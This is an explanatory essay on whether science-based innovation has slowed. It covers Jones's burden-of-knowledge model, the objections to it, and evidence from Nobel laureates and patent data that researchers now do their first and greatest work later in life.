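# Has science-based innovation slowed as the burden of knowledge grew? The evidence, and whether AI research escapes it

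## What would it mean for innovation to have slowed?

Technological innovation means turning new ideas into products and methods that people use. Economists care about its pace because better technology is a large part of why an hour of work produces more now than it did a century ago. Many twentieth-century writers held that innovation was speeding up, and in particular that inventions were reaching the market sooner. Since the 2000s, researchers have gathered evidence that seems to show the opposite: inventors make their first invention later in life, research teams have grown, each researcher seems to add less to progress, and in some fields a new product takes longer to develop. A theory known as the burden of knowledge attributes these findings to newcomers having to learn more and more before they can do new work.

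Whether the findings contradict the older view depends on what "slowed" means. A field can slow in one sense while it speeds up in another, and much of the argument comes from people using the same word for different measures.

### The claim that inventions reach the market faster

The older view is that the time from invention to commercial use shrank over the twentieth century. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), a study that the US Congress had ordered, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress said that "the lag between discovery and commercial application has shortened". Four years later, in *Future Shock*, the American writer Alvin Toffler told a mass readership that the long delays of earlier centuries had become "almost unthinkable".

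In *Innovation*, Fagerberg (2003) defines an invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and an innovation as the first commercialisation of that idea. Under the looser definition in the *Oslo Manual 2018*, a handbook for measuring innovation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a new product or process counts as an innovation once somebody puts it into active use or makes it available to others, whether or not money changes hands. A prototype that never leaves the workshop is not an innovation under either definition. The innovation lag is the time between an invention, or the discovery behind it, and its first commercial use.

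Inventions can take a long time to reach the market for ordinary reasons. They can come from anywhere, including universities, but to sell one, a firm needs production skills, knowledge of the market, a distribution system and money. Often the invention also depends on another that doesn't exist yet. Fagerberg's example is Leonardo da Vinci, who reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an airplane but no engine to power it. The lag was some four centuries if measured from Leonardo's ideas, but short if measured from when a light enough engine existed.

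The measured lag between an invention and its use depends heavily on which start date is chosen, and the end date is not much firmer. Fagerberg quotes a warning from the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg that an innovation does not enter the economy "at a precise date", since the early versions of most important products were crude and later improvements often mattered more. Toffler, for example, counts a century and a half between the first English patent for a typewriter, in 1714, and the first typewriters on sale. But much of that time may have gone into further inventing, so it is odd to treat the whole period as a delay in bringing a finished idea to market.

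A second mistake is to include time after the first sale in the innovation lag. The newest version of the acceleration claim comes from the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights. It reports that the telegraph and the automobile took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. These figures measure diffusion, the spread of a product among its users. For ChatGPT, the count starts at release, when the innovation lag is already over. Diffusion could become almost instantaneous even if the wait before the first sale grew longer.

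Talk of lags also assumes that innovation happens in a sequence. Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, describes two such sequences, one from basic research through applied research to development and the other from invention to diffusion. Scholars have criticised the research-to-development sequence for decades, and the OECD manual also describes theories in which knowledge flows back and forth between the stages. A firm trying to manufacture a product may well have to return to the laboratory. The sequence is still useful for placing evidence before or after an invention, as long as nobody relies too heavily on the exact dates.

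### Pace, output per researcher, and delay

In the plainest sense, innovation in a field has slowed if the technology improves less each year than it used to. That improvement is usually expressed as a percentage change in some measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre of corn.

No such measure exists for a whole economy, so economists fall back on total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a factory makes 100 chairs one year and 102 the next with the same workers, hours and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 2%. Better technology may explain the two extra chairs, but it is not the only possible cause. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence published by the OECD, notes that the American figure can also change because consumers spend more on services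 or workers move house less often, even if research is going no better or worse than before.

Research productivity is a different quantity: the progress each researcher contributes. Economists compute it by dividing the rate of progress by the number of effective researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so it also reflects spending on equipment and materials. Another measure, the innovation lag, is a length of time in years.

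A toy example shows how freely these can move apart. Ten researchers work on a technology and improve it by 2% a year. Forty years later a hundred researchers work on it, and it still improves by 2% a year. (For simplicity each person counts as one effective researcher.)

| | At the start | Forty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 | 100 |
| Rate of progress | 2% a year | 2% a year |
| Progress per researcher | 0.2 percentage points a year | 0.02 percentage points a year |
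| Innovation lag, one possible history | 20 years | 8 years |
| Innovation lag, another possible history | 5 years | 15 years |

Whether innovation has slowed depends on what is measured. The field's product still improves at 2%, so customers would see no slowdown, but each researcher yields a tenth of what one used to, which would alarm whoever pays for the research. To hold the rate at 2%, the field had to double its workforce about every twelve years. No field can do that forever, but progress does not slow while the hiring lasts. Clancy similarly argues that falling research productivity in the real economy does not imply stagnation, because growing research effort has made up for at least part of it.

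The tenfold fall comes partly from measuring progress in percentages. Suppose the technology starts at a performance of 100. The ten researchers add 2 units in the first year, or 0.2 each. After forty years of 2% growth, performance is about 221, so the hundred researchers add about 4.4 units a year, or 0.044 each. Measured in units, output per researcher has fallen by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 10.

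In other cases, whether productivity fell depends on the measure. Suppose ten researchers together add 2 units a year for forty years, starting from 100. Their productivity is constant in units, but the yearly percentage gain falls from 2% to about 1.1%. Clancy reports that people disagree about which measure to use. Some hold that ideas have not become harder to find as long as steady effort brings steady absolute gains. Those who prefer percentages follow models of economic growth, in which steady exponential growth of income requires steady exponential growth of technology.

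The table does not specify the lag because it can hardly be inferred from a rate of progress. A field where every invention takes twenty years to become a product can release as many new products each year as a field where every invention takes two, though its products will be based on older ideas.

A change in the lag between invention and launch affects the pace of launches, but only while the lag is changing. Suppose a field makes ten inventions every year, and over four decades the lag shrinks steadily from twenty years to ten. The products launched in those forty years then draw on fifty years of inventions, so launches run at 12.5 a year. They drop back to ten when the lag stops shrinking. If the lag instead grows from ten years to twenty, thirty years of inventions are spread over forty years of launches, and the rate is 7.5 a year until the lag settles. The rate of invention stays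 the same throughout. People probably confuse pace with lag partly because a shrinking lag looks like faster invention to anyone who sees only the launched products.

The National Commission judged the pace of technological change by output per hour of work and rightly treated the time from discovery to market as a separate matter.

### What the four signs can show

Writers who believe that innovation has slowed usually point to some mix of four signs: inventors who are older at their first invention, larger teams, lower research productivity and longer development times. *The Innovation Paradox* (Sarica and Luo, 2024), for instance, cites the first and third as earlier evidence of a decline. None of the four directly measures how fast a field progresses. That requires the measures discussed above for chips and corn, and total factor productivity.

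Starting to invent later can reduce how much a researcher contributes over a lifetime. Someone who invents from 25 to 65 has forty years to do it, while someone who starts at 30 has thirty-five, an eighth less. If output per working year stays the same, lifetime output also falls by an eighth, though five more years of study might make for a better inventor and so reduce or eliminate the loss. The usual measure of research productivity can miss this loss because students who are not yet on a research payroll aren't counted as researchers.

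Team size is also evidence about output per person, but it is harder to interpret. If an invention used to take two people and now takes four, output per person has halved, provided that the invention is worth the same as before and each person gives it the same share of the year. Output per person hasn't fallen if the four produce something twice as valuable, or if they each divide their time among twice as many projects. We would expect larger teams if no single person could learn enough to do the job alone, but cheap travel and email could also explain them.

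Of the signs of a slowdown, only research productivity directly measures how much progress each researcher contributes. A decline in it doesn't identify the cause, because a heavier burden of knowledge, a shortage of good ideas, or badly run research institutions would each lower it.

All three of these signs concern the work that goes into making an invention, and none measures how long the invention then takes to reach the market. A chemist in 1920 might invent a new material at 26, working alone, and wait twenty-five years to see it on sale. Her successor in 2000 might study until 33, work in a team of seven, cost her employer far more for the same improvement, and see the product on sale after six years. The second chemist shows all three signs of a heavier burden, yet the lag has shrunk by nineteen years, as Toffler would have it. Data on ages and team sizes therefore can't refute the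 acceleration claim, which is about the lag.

The separation is not complete. Research productivity is usually calculated from combined spending on research and development, so a more expensive development stage lowers it too, even if that stage takes no longer. When the lag is measured from a scientific discovery, as the National Commission described it, the invention falls between the discovery and the first sale, so slower inventing would lengthen the lag. Even then, inventors' ages and team sizes would be only indirect evidence of the delay, and measuring it requires dates for both the discovery and the first sale.

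Of the four signs, only longer development bears on the lag, and it may cover only part of it. The National Commission divided the lag into an incubation period, from the basic discovery to the start of commercial development, and a commercial development period, from the commitment of funds to the product's introduction. Suppose incubation falls from twenty years to five while commercial development rises from five years to twelve. Development now takes more than twice as long, but the total has dropped from twenty-five years to seventeen. Longer development therefore counts against the acceleration claim only if incubation has not shortened by more.

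The lag has lengthened mainly in science-heavy fields, whose products depend on recent scientific research. Medicines are the standard example. WIPO uses the label "deep tech" for much the same group, inventions that build on advanced basic science, and includes biotechnology, quantum computing, advanced materials and artificial intelligence. One would expect a growing stock of knowledge to slow these fields most, but they also have other reasons to be slow. Genetically modified crops, for example, have to suit local soil, climate and pests, and regulators have to approve them. Years of field trials and approvals lengthen the lag even if researchers have no more to learn than before.

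If medicines now take longer to get from invention to patient, the acceleration claim isn't true of every technology. It could still be true of the average, which also includes kitchen appliances and phone apps.

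## How can a growing stock of knowledge make innovation harder?

The burden of knowledge theory starts from the fact that everyone is born knowing nothing. People can't inherit an education as they can a factory, so each generation has to learn for itself what the last one knew. As knowledge grows, people have to spend longer learning before they can add to it. The American economist Benjamin Jones built a model of innovation on this. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, took up Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and added that "one must first climb up their backs".

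A newcomer can cope with the growing stock of knowledge by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by mastering a smaller part of the field and relying on colleagues for the rest. Jones illustrates this specialization with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world did, an engineer named Federico Faggin.

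The theory can hold even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever for anyone who reaches the frontier.

### The circle of knowledge

Jones revised the model for the *Review of Economic Studies*, which published it in 2009. The revised version (Jones 2008) divides technology into areas of application, such as airplanes or drugs. Each area rests on foundational knowledge, which for airplanes includes fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and material science. Jones pictures the types of foundational knowledge in an area as points around a circle, and calls the total amount the area's depth, D. A future innovator picks a starting point on the circle and learns the knowledge along an arc from there. Her breadth of expertise, b, is the share of the circle that the arc covers.

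Someone with breadth b in an area of depth D must therefore learn an amount b × D. That education costs (b × D)^e, where e determines how steeply the cost rises. If e is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much, and if e is 2, it costs four times as much. Depth rises with the productivity of the economy, because later students must learn the ideas that raise productivity. When productivity rises by 1%, depth rises by about d%.

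Breadth is worth the effort because a person who knows more facts and methods can combine them in more ways. In the model, an innovator has ideas at a rate proportional to b^k, where b is breadth. Crowding lowers that rate because people in the same specialty partly duplicate each other's work. The existing stock of technology can raise or lower the rate.

Carrying out an idea takes every type of foundational knowledge in the area, so someone on the team must have each type. If each innovator covers a share b of the circle, the smallest possible team has 1/b members, rounded up. Innovators who each cover a quarter of the circle work in teams of four. Those who each cover 30% also need four, because three would leave a tenth of the circle uncovered.

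This is a strict assumption, as many inventions draw on only a small part of their field. In the looser 2005 version, ideas varied in how much knowledge they required, so a specialist could carry out a narrow idea alone, but increasing specialisation still produced larger teams. Both versions also assume that forming a team takes no time or effort. In practice, people spend time finding teammates and explaining things to them, so the model probably understates the drawbacks of specialisation.

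### From narrower expertise to slower growth

Six letters determine the growth rate. The values in the last column are there to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Growth of the population, and so of the number of researchers | 2% a year |
| c | Crowding: how much each researcher loses as a specialty fills up | 0.2 |
| f | Effect of existing knowledge on each researcher's flow of new ideas | 0 |
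| k | Value of breadth for having ideas | 0.5 |
| d | How fast depth grows relative to productivity | 1 or 2 |
| e | Curvature of education cost | 1 |

Innovators keep buying education until a little more breadth of expertise would cost as much as it would earn. Because both the cost and the payoff are powers of b, innovators always spend the same share of their gross lifetime income on education, k/e. That share is a half in the example, which is surely too high in reality. If incomes grow at the rate g, spending on education must also grow at g, and the amount each person learns grows at g/e.

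Meanwhile the depth of knowledge grows at d × g. Breadth is the amount learned divided by the depth, so its growth rate is the difference between the two:

growth of breadth = g/e − dg = −(d − 1/e)g

Expertise narrows only if d is larger than 1/e. People get more education as they get richer, so the stock of knowledge has to grow faster than their education for expertise to narrow.

The last step adds up the researchers. Each one's yearly contribution to productivity grows at fg, minus cn for crowding, minus k(d − 1/e)g for narrower expertise. The number of researchers grows at n. For productivity to grow by a constant percentage, the total added each year must grow as fast as productivity itself, which gives

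g = fg − cn − k(d − 1/e)g + n

and, after collecting the terms in g,

g = (1 − c)n / [1 − f + k(d − 1/e)]

With d = 1, the denominator is 1 and growth is 0.8 × 2%, or 1.6% a year. With d = 2, the denominator is 1.5 and growth is about 1.07% a year. Breadth then also shrinks by about 1.07% a year, so it halves in about 65 years, and a field that two people could once cover together needs four.

The burden is still present at d = 1, where people's growing spending on education just keeps up with the growing depth of knowledge. If knowledge did not get deeper at all (d = 0), growth would be 3.2% a year and each generation would have broader knowledge than the last.

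The heavier burden lowers the growth rate but doesn't make it keep falling. An economy with d = 2 can grow at 1.07% a year indefinitely, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising by 2% a year. Over the 65 years in which breadth halves, the research workforce nearly quadruples. If the workforce stopped growing, productivity would still rise, but by an ever smaller percentage, and the formula would give a long-run growth rate of zero. So the model can explain a fall in growth only if something else has changed, such as slower growth in the number of researchers or an increase in d.

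Falling research productivity is weak evidence about the burden of knowledge. If growth is steady and the number of researchers rises 2% a year, percentage growth per researcher halves every 35 years whether d is 2, 1, or even 0, where expertise is getting broader.

### Why toy inventors and drug inventors start at the same age

Surprisingly, the model predicts that people in deeper fields work in larger teams instead of studying for longer before their first invention.

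Incomes end up equal across fields because innovators choose which field to enter. If drug research paid better than toy design, more people would enter it and duplicate each other's work until the advantage disappeared. If the long training put people off, the few who completed it would have less competition and earn more. Since innovators in every field spend the same share of their income on education, they also end up with equal amounts of education, but the breadth of their knowledge differs.

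Suppose each innovator in a generation can learn 12 units of knowledge. If inventing toys requires 12 units, a toy inventor learns all of them and works alone. If inventing drugs requires 36, a drug inventor learns a third of them and works in a team of three. Both inventors finish their studies at the same time.

Jones tested the prediction on US patents from 1975 to 1999, sorted into 36 technological categories. Patents do not record inventors' ages, so he matched names and zip codes to a public records website and found birth dates for about 56,000 people. In 31 of the 36 categories, the mean age at first patent was between 29.0 and 29.9. Team size varied far more, from an average of 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

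Categories are a crude guide to depth, so Jones also directly measured the knowledge each patent builds on. He counted the patents in its citation tree (those it cites, those they cite, and so on back to 1975) and took the logarithm of the total. Among patents with very large trees, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with about one extra inventor. The same increase was associated with a first patent at most a tenth of a year later. Inventors who worked alone were also less likely to change field after a patent with a large tree, as expected if deep fields make people specialise. In the working paper, Jones put less weight on this result because a large tree may also indicate a field where inventing has recently been easy, which people have little reason to leave.

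The age result is weaker than it looks. Jones compared the categories using only people whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 23 and 33. He had a good reason to restrict the ages, since his data contain no inventors' names from before 1975 and an older person's first recorded patent may not be their first. But the average depends heavily on the age range chosen. Across all fields, it is 27.7 for ages 21 to 31, 29.3 for 23 to 33, and 31.0 for 25 to 35. If half the inventors in some field started at 40, the comparison would miss them. The sample is also unusual because it includes only inventors who, on at least one patent, had not yet assigned the rights to an employer or anyone else. The evidence does suggest that young inventors in deep fields start no later than young inventors in shallow ones, but it provides little information about people who start later in life.

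The finding on team size is based on about two million patents and has no age window. However, drug research may need more people than toy design for reasons unrelated to depth of knowledge, such as labor-intensive laboratory work. The citation trees reduce this concern, because patents with larger trees tend to have larger teams even within the same category.

### Fishing out

Fishing out is the rival idea that good ideas become scarce because earlier researchers found the easy ones first. Jones's formula represents this with a negative f, which means that each researcher, however well trained, adds less as technology advances. The next table compares fishing out with the burden of knowledge, keeping the other values from the example.

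| | Depth keeps pace with education (d = 1, f = 0) | Depth outgrows education (d = 2, f = 0) | Fishing out (d = 1, f = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 1.6% a year | 1.07% a year | 1.07% a year |
| Education spending per innovator | rises 1.6% a year | rises 1.07% a year | rises 1.07% a year |
| Breadth of expertise | constant | halves in about 65 years | constant |
| Team size | constant | doubles in about 65 years | constant |
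| Percentage growth per researcher | halves every 35 years | halves every 35 years | halves every 35 years |

An economist can't tell from productivity and the number of researchers alone whether innovation is getting harder because of the burden of knowledge or because ideas are running short, which is known as fishing out. Jones accepts this and allows for two possibilities. The burden of knowledge may explain what looks like fishing out, or both may be happening, in which case the burden slows growth further.

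More education doesn't by itself show that the burden of knowledge has grown, because in Jones's model people also get more education whenever incomes rise. But if people study for longer and still know a smaller part of their field, the field must have grown, since otherwise the extra study should have left them knowing a larger part. Jones found that US inventors were getting older at their first patent and less likely to switch fields, and he argues that this combination is hard to explain without a growing burden. These findings don't settle whether good ideas are also running out.

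The distinction matters for policy because better teaching would recover some of the lost output if the burden of knowledge is the problem. If the easiest ideas have already been fished out, even a perfectly trained researcher will find less.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2025) disputes fishing out altogether. He argues that science keeps building "taller and taller ladders" that reach high-hanging fruit, and that the tree itself is still growing. One of his examples is the microscope lens that Joseph Jackson Lister made in 1830, which removed much of the blur and false colour of earlier instruments and let biologists see bacteria clearly.

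In the formula, Mokyr's ladders correspond to a positive f. With d = 2 and f = 0.5, they offset the burden completely, and growth returns to 1.6% a year. Breadth then halves in about 43 years instead of 65, because faster progress leaves the next generation with more to learn. Mokyr seems comfortable with this faster narrowing. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), a summary of the lecture, reports his view that individuals may well find knowledge harder to master, but only because there is more and more of it.

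Mokyr and Jones can both be right about how researchers work, but they differ on how much new instruments help. Mokyr gives examples of new instruments opening up whole fields, but they don't establish how often this happens. Jones points out that research effort grew enormously over the twentieth century while the growth rate of total factor productivity stayed flat. If opportunities had been expanding fast enough to offset the burden of knowledge, the extra effort should have produced faster growth.

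### Tabarrok's objections

In *Against the Burden of Knowledge* (2024), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok makes the most direct case against the theory. He first argues that knowledge does not always accumulate. By the fifteenth century, he writes, improving on Ptolemy's model of the heavens, in which the planets circle the Earth with many extra loops, took a lifetime of study. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, and later astronomers could improve his model without learning Ptolemy's loops. Tabarrok says there are thousands of other examples, including relativity, symbolic algebra and chemistry.

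In the working paper, Jones notes that new ideas may replace or simplify old ones, so that d could even be negative, and he lists scientific revolutions among the possible escapes from the burden. The disagreement is about how common they are. A reader who replied to Tabarrok on the forum LessWrong doubted that there are thousands of cases like Ptolemy's, since physics students still begin with Newton, whose mechanics remains a very good approximation. The same reader observed that whoever develops a new model has to master the old one first, if only to explain why the new one is better, which would mean that a revolution reduces the burden only for later generations.

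*It seems hard to avoid scientific stagnation*, an essay responding to Tabarrok, adds that simpler theories need not mean less to learn overall. It compares science to a hard drive filling up with programs that each explain some part of the world. A breakthrough like Copernicus's compresses some of the programs, but scientists keep adding new ones because they want to explain more. I find this persuasive as a long-run tendency, but it doesn't show whether compression or growth was faster in any particular decade.

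Tabarrok's second objection is that people can use knowledge without learning it. Someone starting a software company doesn't have to study semiconductor physics, because that knowledge is already built into the laptop. Scientists likewise buy electron microscopes and protein synthesizers that they could never build. In Tabarrok's view, this kind of specialisation speeds up research.

The model leaves out knowledge that teams can buy inside a product, because it assumes somebody on the team must hold every piece of foundational knowledge. Nobody on the team has to learn the knowledge built into a product they buy, so the field's effective depth is smaller than a citation tree would suggest. However, *It seems hard to avoid scientific stagnation* points out that people can use a tool they don't understand but will struggle to improve it. The engineers who design the next laptop still face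 the full depth of their own field. Tools therefore move the burden onto fewer people, which helps most where the tools are already good enough.

The essay also reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Jones does, that in the long run nearly all scientific effort could go into teaching what earlier scientists found. In Jones's model, education never takes more than a fixed share of income because people can always specialise further. The essay questions whether they can, because if important ideas come from combining distant fields, experts may eventually become too narrow to have them, however many experts there are.

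Tabarrok's third objection is that decaying academic institutions would also produce the older researchers, larger teams and narrower careers cited as evidence of a growing burden of knowledge. He argues that grant reviewers favour an ageing circle of insiders and safe, labour-intensive projects, and that universities keep adding hurdles for newcomers. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* argues instead that ideas naturally get harder to find and that our culture has not become worse at finding them.

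Jones's evidence comes from patents, most of which belong to companies. Jones found that age and team size rose under every type of patent owner, including corporations and governments, and grant committees can hardly have caused all of that. Academic decay also doesn't readily explain why patents that build on more knowledge have larger teams. It could still explain much of what happens in universities, and it could have made the trends steeper there.

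In a reply to a reader on the Progress Forum, Tabarrok suggested that returns to research could fall within every subfield yet stay constant overall if researchers keep finding new subfields. Jones's model doesn't include young fields where there is still little to learn, because it has a fixed number of areas and the amount to learn in each grows as productivity rises. If such fields open often enough, researchers can avoid much of this growing burden by moving to them.

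## Do innovators make their first and greatest inventions later in life?

If newcomers have more to learn than their predecessors did, they should start inventing later. Over the twentieth century, the most celebrated scientists and inventors did start later. There is less evidence on ordinary inventors, and for both groups it is easier to show the delay than to show that a growing stock of knowledge caused it.

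### Nobel laureates and great inventors

Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, compiled two lists of outstanding people. One contains all 547 winners of the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics from 1901 to 2003. The other, drawn from two almanacs of technology, contains 286 inventors, such as Frank Whittle, who built a jet engine, and Leo Baekeland, who made the plastic Bakelite. Jones looked up when the laureates did their winning research, which is usually long before the prize. Only 7% of people appear on both lists, so each is a fairly independent check on the other.

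Prodigies are rare on both. Einstein and Dirac did major work at 26, but only 7% of these people had made their great contribution by that age. About 42% made it in their thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50. The average age also rose over time:

| | Nobel laureates | Great inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at achievement | 38.6 | 39.0 |
| Rise per century | 5.8 years | 4.9 years |
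| Rise per century, allowing for field and country of birth | 7.8 years | 8.2 years |

The rise is steeper after the adjustment because great work shifted towards fields and countries where people do such work at a younger age, which held down the average age. The estimate for inventors is rough, with a 95% range of about 2 to 15 years per century.

### An older population or a later start?

A rising average age at discovery doesn't prove that people make discoveries later in life, because the population also grew older. Suppose a country has equal numbers of 30-year-old and 50-year-old scientists, and the 30-year-olds are twice as likely to make a great discovery in any given year. Two thirds of discoveries then come from the younger group, and the average age at discovery is 36.7. If the 50-year-olds come to outnumber the 30-year-olds two to one, each group makes half the discoveries and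 the average rises to 40, even though the chance of a discovery at each age hasn't changed.

To separate the two effects, Jones wrote the share of great achievements that come from people of age a as

share(a) = p(a) × x(a) / [sum of p × x over all ages]

where p(a) is the share of the population at that age and x(a) is its innovation potential, meaning how likely an average person of that age is to produce a great achievement compared with people of other ages. He took p from US censuses, which limited the main analysis to the 294 American-born people on his lists. He then estimated x as a hill with two slopes: potential rises as people finish training and begin research, and falls again in later life. Either slope could shift as the century went on.

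Only the early slope shifted. The average age at which these people became active innovators rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, and the age of peak potential rose from around 30 to nearly 40. The result is nearly the same whether p describes all Americans, American workers, or scientists and engineers.

Jones then split the eight-year rise in the average age at achievement into two parts. The later start alone would have raised the average by about five years if the population had kept its 1950 age mix, and the ageing population alone would have raised it by about three if potential at each age had stayed at its 1950 level. So roughly 60% of the rise reflects a real change in when people do their best work, and the rest reflects an older population.

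An eight-year delay matters because innovators have few productive years. In Jones's main estimates, their potential has fallen by half by some point between 45 and 50. Because they have not become more productive at older ages to make up for the late start, he estimates that the delay reduces their lifetime potential by about 30%.

That figure is less certain than the later start. When Jones also let the steepness of the slopes change over the century, the estimated delay at the start fell to between six and six and a half years, and the later slope shifted one to three years later in life, with standard errors of three to seven years. Innovators may therefore make up some of the lost time later in life. In one version, the span between the average start and the halving of potential shrinks from 20.7 years to 16.9, or by just under a fifth.

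The method also compares ages only with each other. If longer training made people better researchers in every later year, the curve of output by age would keep the same shape and the method would miss the improvement. The 30% loss from a shorter career therefore assumes that each working year is as productive as before.

Jones uses this 30% loss from shorter careers to explain part of the fall in research productivity. The number of knowledge-producing workers in the United States grew about 19-fold over the century, while the absolute yearly gain in output per person grew about sixfold, so each worker added about a third as much in 2000 as in 1900. Jones attributes nearly half of that decline to shorter careers, which seems too much because the losses multiply. Shorter careers would have reduced each worker's contribution to 70% of its 1900 level, and something else must have more than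 halved that to reach a third. If progress is measured as percentage growth, each worker's contribution fell to about a nineteenth, and shorter careers explain much less of the decline.

### Does longer training explain the delay?

The age at which laureates earned their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, also rose, by about four years per century. That is half of the eight-year delay in starting a career. Postdoctoral posts and learning on the job may account for some of the rest.

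Jones used the two world wars to test whether training delays achievement. He compared future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate in 1914 or 1939 with those at the same stage in other years, since the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. Both wars delayed their doctorates by about two years. The Second World War also delayed their great achievements by two to three years. Jones found almost no effect on achievement from the First World War, but only ten laureates were between degrees when it began, too few to be conclusive. People who were aged 20 to 25 during either war were also much less likely to produce a great innovation between 25 and 30, even though the fighting was over by then.

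So future laureates completed the training that war had interrupted, but we can't tell from this whether they wanted the knowledge or the qualification. A chemist who needed a doctorate for a laboratory post would have finished it even if she learned little in the last two years.

Later work suggests a weaker link between the age at which scientists take their highest degree and the age at which they make their great contribution than the parallel trends imply. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, studied 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. Those who took their highest degree one year later made their great contribution only about 0.3 years later on average.

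The comparison probably understates the effect of training, because the date of a doctorate is a poor guide to when someone became able to do research. The economist Ronald Coase received his doctorate at 41, after years of successful work. Still, extra years in graduate school do not account for the whole delay in achievement.

### The exception of quantum physics

Physics laureates briefly did their prize-winning work at younger ages. Before 1905, 60% of them had done it by 40. According to Jones and Weinberg, that share rose to a peak of 78% in 1934 and then fell to 19% by 2000. The share who had done it by 30 peaked at 31% in 1923 and was almost zero by the end of the century. In chemistry, the share who had done it by 40 fell from about two thirds in 1900 to almost none in 2000, with no comparable rise in between. In medicine, prize-winning work before 30 became rarer, but the share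 done by 40 changed little.

The period when young physicists stood out coincided with the development of quantum mechanics, which historians usually date from 1900 to 1927. Werner Heisenberg developed his version in 1925, at 23. Two years earlier he had nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. His example weakens a LessWrong reader's claim to Tabarrok that whoever develops a new theory must first master the old one, since Heisenberg had evidently not mastered all of it.

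If the revolution made old knowledge less necessary, physicists should have relied less on old papers. Jones and Weinberg compared the age of the references in each year's 100 most-cited physics papers with the age of references in other sciences. Physicists' preference for recent work was strongest around 1935. The preference also appeared when Jones and Weinberg tracked the same individuals over time, so established physicists were turning to newer work too. Earning a doctorate young also became more common in physics, then less common again.

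Another explanation for the dip in ages is that physics became more theoretical. Theorists made their great contributions about 4.4 years earlier in life than experimenters, and theory's share of prize-winning physics peaked at 46% in 1933. This shift explains only part of the dip, because ages also fell and rose again within each group.

The timing is imprecise, with a 95% range of 1905 to 1942 for the 1923 peak. Jones and Weinberg do not claim a cause, and a young discipline with many open posts might have favoured young people anyway. Even so, the episode is the best evidence that the age of achievement depends on how much a newcomer has to learn, because the age moved in both directions. It also supports Tabarrok's claim that new theories can lighten the burden of knowledge. But it happened once in three fields over a century, and by the end of the century physicists were achieving later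 in life than before the episode began.

### First patents

Jones also studied ordinary inventors, not just Nobel Prize winners. His study of US patents found that inventors in different fields start at similar ages. It also found that, among inventors who first appeared in the records after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

At that pace, the average would rise 6.6 years in a century, close to the trend among the great inventors. However, the records end in 1999, so the series covers only about fourteen years, during which the average rose by less than one year. The patent data don't show whether the same pace held in 1920 or 1950.

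The rise appears in all six broad classes of technology and in 29 of the 36 narrower categories. It probably reflects inventors finishing their education later, since the time between an inventor's successive inventions is short and did not lengthen.

The sample is less reassuring, because Jones found birth dates for only a quarter of the 224,152 inventors he searched for, and that quarter was not random. The trends in team size and specialisation also appear within this group, and controlling for the observable differences changed the age results little. But neither check rules out unobserved differences between inventors whose birth dates are easy to find and the rest.

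Age windows that begin at 35 show no upward trend. This fits the study of great inventors, where the change was also confined to the start of the career. The claim therefore applies only to people who begin fairly young. Many people begin later. In later patent data, 22% of first-time filers were over 50, according to Brandeis University's *The age of invention*.

Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman, in *The Age of Invention*, found ages for about 1.5 million inventor records on US patents granted between 1976 and 2018, which could extend the series by almost two decades. Their companion study, *Invention and the Life Course* (2023), uses patent data to compare the work of younger and older inventors. Among people who invent alone, older inventors cite a larger and more varied set of earlier patents, but later patents cite their work less. This comparison between age groups doesn't show whether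 inventors now start later than they did in 1999.

### Longer lives, credentials, grants and prizes

Longer lives could lead people to study for longer even if the amount to learn had not grown. In the model Jones uses for training decisions, people stop studying when the benefit of another year of study over the rest of their career no longer exceeds the value of the year of research they would give up. A longer career gives them more years to benefit from their training, so they study for longer.

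But the extra years came too late in life to matter much. An American man who had reached the age of 10 in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few people on Jones's lists did great work after that. Better health doesn't fit the evidence either, because it should have raised output in later life, where Jones found no clear gain. An earlier version of his study included athletes as a comparison. NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* (2005) reports that the ages of record-setters in track and field and of baseball's most valuable players did not shift. Athletes also benefited from better health, but under the rules of their sports they had little more to learn than before. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, since sprinters may face physical limits that chemists don't.

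Credential requirements are a more serious alternative explanation for the later start. If universities and employers demand longer qualifications than the work requires, people will start later without being any better prepared. Jones's evidence that inventors also became more specialised makes it unlikely that credentials are the whole explanation, but unnecessary requirements could still account for some of the delay.

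The grant system has probably delayed careers in biomedicine. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* reports that researchers with PhDs received their first grant as principal investigator from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. That increase is several times faster than the rise in laureates' age at doctorate. Biology probably didn't become so much harder to learn in that time, and competition for grants and permanent posts is an obvious alternative explanation. Still, grants can't explain the trend in every field. Jones points out that prize-winning economists also do their major work later than they used to, and few of them needed large grants.

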